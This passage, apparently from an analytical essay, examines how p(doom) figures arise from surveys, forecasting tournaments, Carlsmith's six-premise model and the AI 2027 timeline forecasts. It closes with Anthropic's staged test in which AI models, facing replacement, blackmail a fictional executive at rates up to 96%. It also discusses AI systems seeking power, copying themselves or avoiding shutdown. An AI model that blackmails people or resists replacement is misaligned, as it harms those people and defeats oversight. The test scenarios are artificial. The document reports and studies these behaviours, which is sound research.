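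*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Studying the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to study them, so a reader can't use the correlation to decide whose number to trust. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, which a person could hold with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%.

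### How a share of researchers becomes a probability

Findings about how many people gave a high answer are easy to misreport. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, said there was at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. A writer can shorten this to "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance", which keeps only the top of the range. Shortening it further to "experts say there is a 10% chance" leaves out the respondents who gave less than 10% and drops the words "at least".

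Grace and colleagues chose the 10% figure as a cutoff for counting answers, and other cutoffs would have produced other headlines. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% gave them at least 10%, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. The headlines "Experts say 5%", "Experts say 10%" and "Experts say 25%" would all rest on the same answers.

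BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances* did this with the lowest cutoff, telling readers that more than 1,500 AI researchers put the chance of superhuman AI wiping out humanity at 5%. The 1,500 are probably the 58% of some 2,700 respondents who gave at least 5%, or about 1,560 people. Some of them gave far more than 5%, and more than 1,100 other respondents gave less.

A writer who wants to reassure people can cite the same survey, since 68% of the AI researchers who responded thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is consistent with thinking good outcomes more likely.

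### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and let participants argue, unlike surveys, in which people are paid for their time whether or not they are right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity this century. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

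According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, an eightfold difference. Neither group changed the other's views much, although they had months to try and an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

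A reader who prefers the superforecasters' number has to assume that skill at predicting events a year or two away carries over to the year 2100. Preferring the experts' number requires assuming that knowing how AI works helps predict its effects on civilization, and that people who choose to study a danger do not tend to overrate it. Stating any of these assumptions as fact would be wishful extrapolation. Forecasters also lack the usual incentive to be accurate on this question, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

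### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's attempt to find out why the tournament's two groups disagreed about AI. The institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom the project found through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Because the institute picked both groups for their disagreement, neither group's median represents the views of experts in general.

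Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the debate did not cause all of that drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

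Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, as each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a concerned person who gives a catastrophe 25% and knows of a possible event, itself 20% likely, that would lower this to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the person's estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because

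0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A good crux is one where the two numbers on the left are far apart. One of the best the groups found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and the concerned would worry less without one. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving roughly 95% of their disagreement.

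The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed partly about timing. Both thought AI would very probably outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median estimates were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). Yet the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

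The median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. Several skeptics said that AI is not harmless, though a reader who saw only the 0.12% could easily conclude that they thought it was. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The disagreement rested on different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Manski's law of decreasing credibility supports the skeptics' distrust of long arguments, because each step adds an assumption, but it doesn't support their assumption of slow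 change, which is a strong one to make about the next 77 years.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes the eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040, a 24% chance of being comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance of being comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters, who had been more cautious nine months earlier, gave nearly the same figures. The summary contains no probability of extinction, so it does not update the tournament's estimates.

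The panelists also predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI here meant an affordable system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

Questions about what other panelists will say are practical because somebody can score them later without defining AGI to everyone's satisfaction, but the answers are easy to misreport. In the panel's first waves, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report initially gave this as a plain probability, and Aigazine told its readers that experts were "putting 23% odds" on rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23 panelists in 100 would choose the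 rapid scenario would also answer 23%, while being sure that most of the panel would choose slower ones. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after critics pointed out the problem.

### Comparing one person's number with another's

Survey respondents at least answer the same few questions, whereas the p(doom) figures of well-known people are collected from interviews, podcasts and posts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Dario Amodei. It warns that many of these people give no timeframe and that they mean different things by "doom".

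Hinton's and Amodei's estimates are for different events. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hinton's 10–20% is the chance that AI causes human extinction, whereas Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without killing everyone. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which of them thinks extinction is more likely. Amodei's figure for extinction would be about 8%, lower than Hinton's, if extinction makes up a third of the bad futures he has in mind, but higher than Hinton's if it makes up nearly all of them.

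Axios gives no deadline for either figure. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at over 10% within a decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would grow to about 27% over thirty years and 55% over seventy-five. But if nearly all of the danger falls in the few years when people first build superintelligence, and those years are close, the figure would barely grow. So we can't tell whether Hubinger is more worried than Hinton without a theory of when the danger comes.

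Conditions can matter just as much. Someone may put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if a company builds superintelligence this century, and think there is a 40% chance of that happening. If AI could cause the catastrophe only in this way, this person's overall estimate is 10%. Interviewers seldom ask whether they are getting the conditional or the overall estimate, or whether it allows for governments stepping in, although the concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 clearly thought that government action mattered.

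Even the same person can appear with very different numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton at about 50%. Perhaps he changed his mind or was answering a different question, but a list of numbers alone doesn't show the reason. Averaging makes matters worse. The midpoint of Hinton's range is 15%, and averaging that with Amodei's 25% gives 20%, but this isn't the probability of any event that either man described.

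### Beliefs that nobody can score yet

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have counted past fires. No one has a count of civilizations that built superintelligence, so a p(doom) only measures how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. A larger sample would let Grace and colleagues estimate researchers' average opinion more precisely, but it would not make them more certain of what AI will do.

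Agreement among estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in the first row of the survey table. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, so they probably repeat much of the same opinion, and their closer agreement doesn't show that they measured the risk more precisely. Human experts also read one another, and in the eight-week project one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did.

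Ordinary forecasts can be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Weather forecasters can pass or fail this test within months. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested this way because there will never be a series of cases to count, and a long wait tells us little. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.12%, with the risk spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023. The concerned forecaster then gives the world a 98% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe, and the skeptic gives it 99.99%. If the world does reach 2030 without one, both will have expected it, and neither will have much reason to change their estimate.

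The best available substitute is accuracy on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The experts seem to have done better on AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that they gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, against 9.7% for the superforecasters, so both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The gap between them is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. Whether it is also a reason to trust the experts' 3% for extinction depends on how much of that estimate rests on the speed of AI progress and how much on beliefs about AI's goals and society's response, which the 38 questions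 may not have tested.

Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. The answers only have to be sincere for that purpose. Second, governments have to guess, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on some view of its harms and benefits. She would rather have the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

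Asking people is also more informative when the questions go beyond a single number. The skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% show only that experts disagree. The institute also asked both groups for dates, about other bad outcomes, and about what would change their minds. Their answers show that they agree about how capable AI will become this century but disagree about what happens next.

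## Risk numbers that come from a model

An analyst who distrusts single gut estimates can break a question into steps, put a number on each step and calculate the answer. Readers can then see the assumptions and change them, which they cannot do with a single p(doom) figure. But the calculation adds no evidence, so if the inputs are guesses, the output is also a guess, and one or two inputs may largely determine it.

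### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the eight-week debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters. The paper considers APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to seize power and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

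His argument has six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
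| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

Carlsmith's premises are connected, but he can still multiply their probabilities because each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, his estimates imply that people can build APS systems in 650. They have strong reasons to do so in 80% of those, or 520, and alignment is hard in 40% of the 520, or 208. The remaining premises reduce the 208 to about 135, then 54, then 51. The calculation uses the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which holds for any two events, whether or not they are independent.

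A reader who overlooks the words "given the premises above" can badly misjudge the probability that all six premises hold. If the six figures described each premise taken alone, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would each hold in 400 of the 1,000 futures. If they held in the same 400, and the other premises held in all of those too, the probability of all six would be 40%. That is the maximum, because a combination is never more probable than its least probable part. If the two groups of 400 did not overlap, the probability would be zero.

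For any six events, the probability that all of them happen lies between

max(0, sum of the six probabilities − 5) and the smallest of the six.

The lower limit assumes that the failures overlap as little as possible. It is 100% minus the sum of their probabilities, or 0% if that sum exceeds 100%. Carlsmith's six probabilities add up to 385%, so the failures add up to 215% and the lower limit is 0%. The upper limit is 40%, the smallest of the six. The same numbers therefore give 5% if they are conditional and anything from 0% to 40% if they are not. Comparing the two results is a small example of what Manski calls layered analysis, since it shows how much of the precision comes from a single assumption.

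### Which premises move the answer

Doubling any one premise's probability doubles the product, but only a premise at 50% or less has room to double. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 80%, for example, gives 10.3%. Setting one premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 5.4% for catastrophe, 6.4% for incentives, 7.9% for either feasibility or damage, and 12.8% for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment. Setting both of the last two to 100% gives 32%. Lowering a premise has no such limit, because putting any one of them near zero puts the result near zero.

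Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Lowering the probabilities of all six premises by 20 percentage points gives a final estimate of 0.4%, and raising them by 20 points, with a cap at 100%, gives 26%. Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high figures and got a range of about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

Few people who publish a risk number are as open about its limits as Carlsmith. He asks readers to hold his figures "very lightly" and says that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. His range of 1% to 40% resembles Manski's interval estimate, but both ends are judgments, like the figures in the middle. The 65% for feasibility comes from a personal forecast that he does not explain in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He could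 estimate the probability of disempowerment only by reasoning about how governments and companies might respond to a kind of disaster that had never happened.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their comments. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, by Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest, although half of the reviewers were at 2% or below. Some of the estimates, with Carlsmith's for comparison, were:

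| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
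| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo give almost the same probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and exactly the same probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But when the probabilities for all the premises are multiplied, their overall estimates differ by a factor of about two million. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 750 and disempowerment for a factor of 190, while incentives and damage together account for a factor of less than 14. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are also the premises that could raise Carlsmith's own estimate the most.

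Two reviewers both reached a total of 2%, but for opposite reasons, so the totals alone would make them seem to agree. The philosopher David Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at only 10%, but thought severe damage very likely once alignment had proved hard. An anonymous software engineer put feasibility at 90% and damage at 10%. If APS systems arrived next year and neither reviewer changed any other number, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would stay under 3%.

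Much of the argument over disempowerment concerns warning shots, meaning accidents bad enough to frighten people but not to wipe them out. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubts that there will be many, because he expects AI to pass quickly from being unable to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get. He cites COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and notes that governments still did not ban the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but replies that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island changed how societies treated nuclear power. Both are extrapolating from past disasters to one that nobody has seen, and the record doesn't show whose examples are the better guide.

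In 2023, 21 superforecasters estimated probabilities for the same six premises. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's for feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but much lower for damage (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). Their overall figure was 1%, while multiplying the six medians gives only 0.2%. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of each person's product need not equal the product of the group's medians. But a reader who had only the six medians and multiplied them would report a risk a fifth as large as the group's own figure.

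Carlsmith, by contrast, raised his own estimate to above 10% in a note of May 2022, without giving new figures for the premises. In his replies to Soares, he had mentioned considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be most of the way to losing control. To reach 10% through that premise alone, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to about 78%.

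### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares objects to Carlsmith's method as well as his inputs. An author who wants to look uncertain about every step tends to choose numbers near 50%, and multiplying *n* such numbers gives about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give about 12.5%, whatever the question, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and their favorite example is a forecast about Donald Trump. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The original 2% may have been a fair estimate, since Trump's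 success surprised many people. The error was more likely in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster first thought, and forecasters find it hard to imagine that surprise fully in advance. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

Carlsmith answers that some outcomes do require many things to happen. His example is someone who wins the lottery and soon afterward, on New Year's Day, is struck by lightning during a shark attack. Anyone who estimated the probability of that in one step would be hiding how many things have to happen. He also rewrote his own argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking with the original six premises.

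Soares also tried both versions and got 77% with three steps and about 69% with six. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by about eight points, which is far too little to explain the gap of more than 70 points between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

Whether the steps are conditions for disaster or for survival matters more. Soares points out that someone could just as well list what humanity needs in order to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely and disaster 77.5% likely. Choosing moderate numbers produces a low risk estimate when disaster requires every condition to hold, and a high one when survival does. In Manski's voucher example, the conclusion likewise depended on who had to prove their case.

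Another objection is that Carlsmith's steps leave out some routes to disaster. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith agrees that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doubts that they make up half of the risk, because nearly every AI takeover story he has heard involves strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. Eli Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%.

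*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Silver's mistake, where adding more routes to catastrophe can make the risk look too high. If an author lists ten separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each an independent, modest-sounding 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. An author can therefore play down a risk by adding steps or play it up by adding routes. A reader can check for both by also estimating the chance of safety, starting from what it would require, and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to roughly 100%.

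### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland later wrote *AI 2027* with three other authors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The group published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and government policy determines whether it then kills everyone. Five research supplements accompanied the story, including Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's forecast of when AI would outdo human programmers.

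That forecast gives dates, not a probability of catastrophe, so it bears mainly on Carlsmith's feasibility premise. Even if APS systems were certain to arrive, his estimate would rise only to 7.9%, unless their early arrival also changed other premises. Early arrival might do so, because people would have less time to solve the alignment problem.

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of their two methods uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people, then finds the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes. They estimated how quickly it was doubling, and each chose a length that would indicate a superhuman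 coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, which is 80 times as long.

The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the code behind the forecast. titotal, a computational physicist, objected most to how Lifland and Jurkovic made the task length grow. Each gave about a 40% chance to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, with a central estimate of 4.5 months. They gave another 40% or so to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case *n* doublings take

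4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Getting from 15 minutes of work to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months if the doubling time is constant and 29 if it shrinks. Getting to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 if it shrinks. Shrinking doubling times therefore bring the superhuman coder closer and hide most of the disagreement between the forecasters, whose dates end up about eight months apart instead of 28. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, one of which assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially.

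As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the formula allows infinitely many doublings within 45 months, and the task length becomes infinite on that date whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting length in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. One could defend the curve as an approximation that holds for only a few years, and the model does stop using it once the task length reaches the chosen threshold. But that defence still requires a reason for choosing this particular curve, and titotal found the reasons given weak. One was that METR's data showed faster doubling in 2024 and 2025 than before, but this rested on few data points and could have been a temporary burst. Another was that going from a week-long task to a year-long one may take fewer new skills than going from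 an hour to a week.

### Six curves through the same data

Without endorsing any of them, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some points.

| Assumed growth in task length | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s shrinking doublings, with faster AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
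| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Fast at first, then leveling off | never | never |

The data are therefore consistent with a superhuman coder arriving any time from 2026 to never, and any narrower forecast comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The spread is similar to the one for concealed-handgun laws, but here more data will arrive. The first two curves already look wrong, because no superhuman coder had appeared by mid-2026.

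Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human. Such a curve needs a ceiling, and they set it at 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5, so their test showed little about how much the forecast depended on the ceiling.

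The forecasters entered their own dates for reaching the target into the simulation instead of using the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates. They then added estimates for several further gaps between doing well on the test and being a superhuman coder. In this method, removing the assumption that AI speeds up AI research made Lifland's median date four years later.

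### The authors' reply and revisions

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment under titotal's critique. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and apologized for a widely shared graph that did not show a typical run of their model. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland wrote that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance by the end of 2027 above 10%. He also argued that a forecast of this kind requires judgment, and that a flawed model people can criticize is better than none. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

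Mowshowitz has a point, because a curve can fit the past badly and still be right about the future. But if the data don't show which curve is right, the choice has to rest on something else, and Lifland acknowledged that his existing beliefs probably played a part. He had tried not to tune the parameters to them, "though I of course probably implicitly did to some extent." Another commenter thought the model was best seen as a check that the authors' views did not contradict known trends, not as the source of those views. That is a reasonable use for a model, but such a check is much weaker evidence than a forecast derived from data.

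The authors have since revised the model several times. A mid-2025 version moved Lifland's medians to 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. By mid-2026 the group had stopped relying on task length alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in that approach, including disagreement about accelerating growth that can lead to vastly different predictions. This weakness is close to titotal's main complaint. The milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

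The authors now favor a method that starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, they assume that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

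This model is less sensitive to the target. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The model is more sensitive to present uplift, which people can at least try to measure but have not agreed on. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

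Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, company revenue and task length gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He calls the three methods independent, but he guessed the inputs to all of them. The authors concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters, although they tried not to look at the results first.

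### The forecast and the year in the title

In December 2026 the year in the title has not begun, so nobody can say the scenario has failed. In the mid-2026 update, the authors graded their own predictions and judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. They thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They thought the section on the middle of the year was less accurate, since China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. All their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They admit they had not made this clear before.

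Titotal, a critic of the project, notes that none of the story's authors had 2027 as their median year. They offered it as a plausible year. The project's website called predicting superhuman AI in 2027 "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting a third world war. The original model gave medians of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder with the forecasters' own inputs, and 2032 with inputs from a third group, FutureSearch. Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he suspected that the model had flaws he had not found.

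Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its prediction. El Louadi sums up its thesis as "Superhuman AI likely by 2027". When the authors published later dates, The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, as though 2027 had been his forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, accusing several news articles, including one in the *Guardian*, of "substantial errors".

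The authors share some of the blame, because they put a single year in the title, told the story month by month, and circulated a smooth curve that their model had not produced. In the discussion under titotal's critique, Lifland agreed that people could get the wrong impression, because the timelines forecast did not say prominently how much it relied on personal estimates. He was considering a disclaimer but feared it would push some readers "too much toward thinking it's useless", though he said this might be motivated reasoning.

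## How AI companies present tests and safety judgments

Unlike forecasters, AI companies can run experiments on the systems people are worried about. But they choose which experiments to run and how to describe the results, and they can gain or lose money depending on how the public interprets those results.

AI companies can benefit financially from alarming results as well as reassuring ones. An alarming result can serve as advertising, since a model capable enough to be dangerous is probably also worth paying for. It can also help a company argue for rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended its best-known study of dangerous behavior by calling on developers to "publicly disclose how they test for and mitigate a range of risks". Anthropic had just done so itself. Such a rule would be more expensive for a competitor that tests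 less, though that doesn't make it a bad rule.

AI companies also have a financial incentive to say their models are safe. Businesses won't give a model access to their email if they expect it to act against them, and a company that calls its own product dangerous invites lawsuits and regulation.

One assessment can support both reassuring and alarming messages. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of acting by itself in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took its headline from the company's admission that, in some tests, Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons and other crimes. Both statements can be true, since giving small amounts of help in a test is far from contributing significantly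 to a catastrophe. Readers need to check each statement against the experiment behind it to find out whether it goes beyond the evidence.

### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model independently chooses a harmful action. The study is a staged test, meaning that it puts a model in an invented situation to see whether it will misbehave. Each model played "Alex", an AI that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. The model could learn from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. In the main version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, while the company was becoming more global in outlook.

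The researchers tried to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The team kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to do harm. It then tested 16 models from several companies on the revised prompts, running each model 100 times.

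The rate of blackmail depended heavily on what the researchers put into the story. The last column is a simple average of the published rates.

| What the model faced | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | All 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat and no conflict over goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement by a model with the same goals | 86% | 0% | 33% |
| Replacement by a model with opposing goals | 96% | 80% | 62% |

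The famous 96% comes from the last row. With 100 runs, it is a fairly precise estimate (the range is about 90% to 98%) of how often Claude Opus 4 attempts blackmail when given this exact prompt. The rate can be very different with other prompts. For example, the blackmail rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 80% when the researchers gave it a goal that its replacement opposed.

Even a careful reader could overestimate how often the models as a group attempted blackmail. The study's first chart shows five models from five companies, all with blackmail rates of 79% or higher. A fuller chart further down shows that four of the 16 models had rates of 15% or lower, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic itself. Meta's model never attempted blackmail until the researchers added something to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%.

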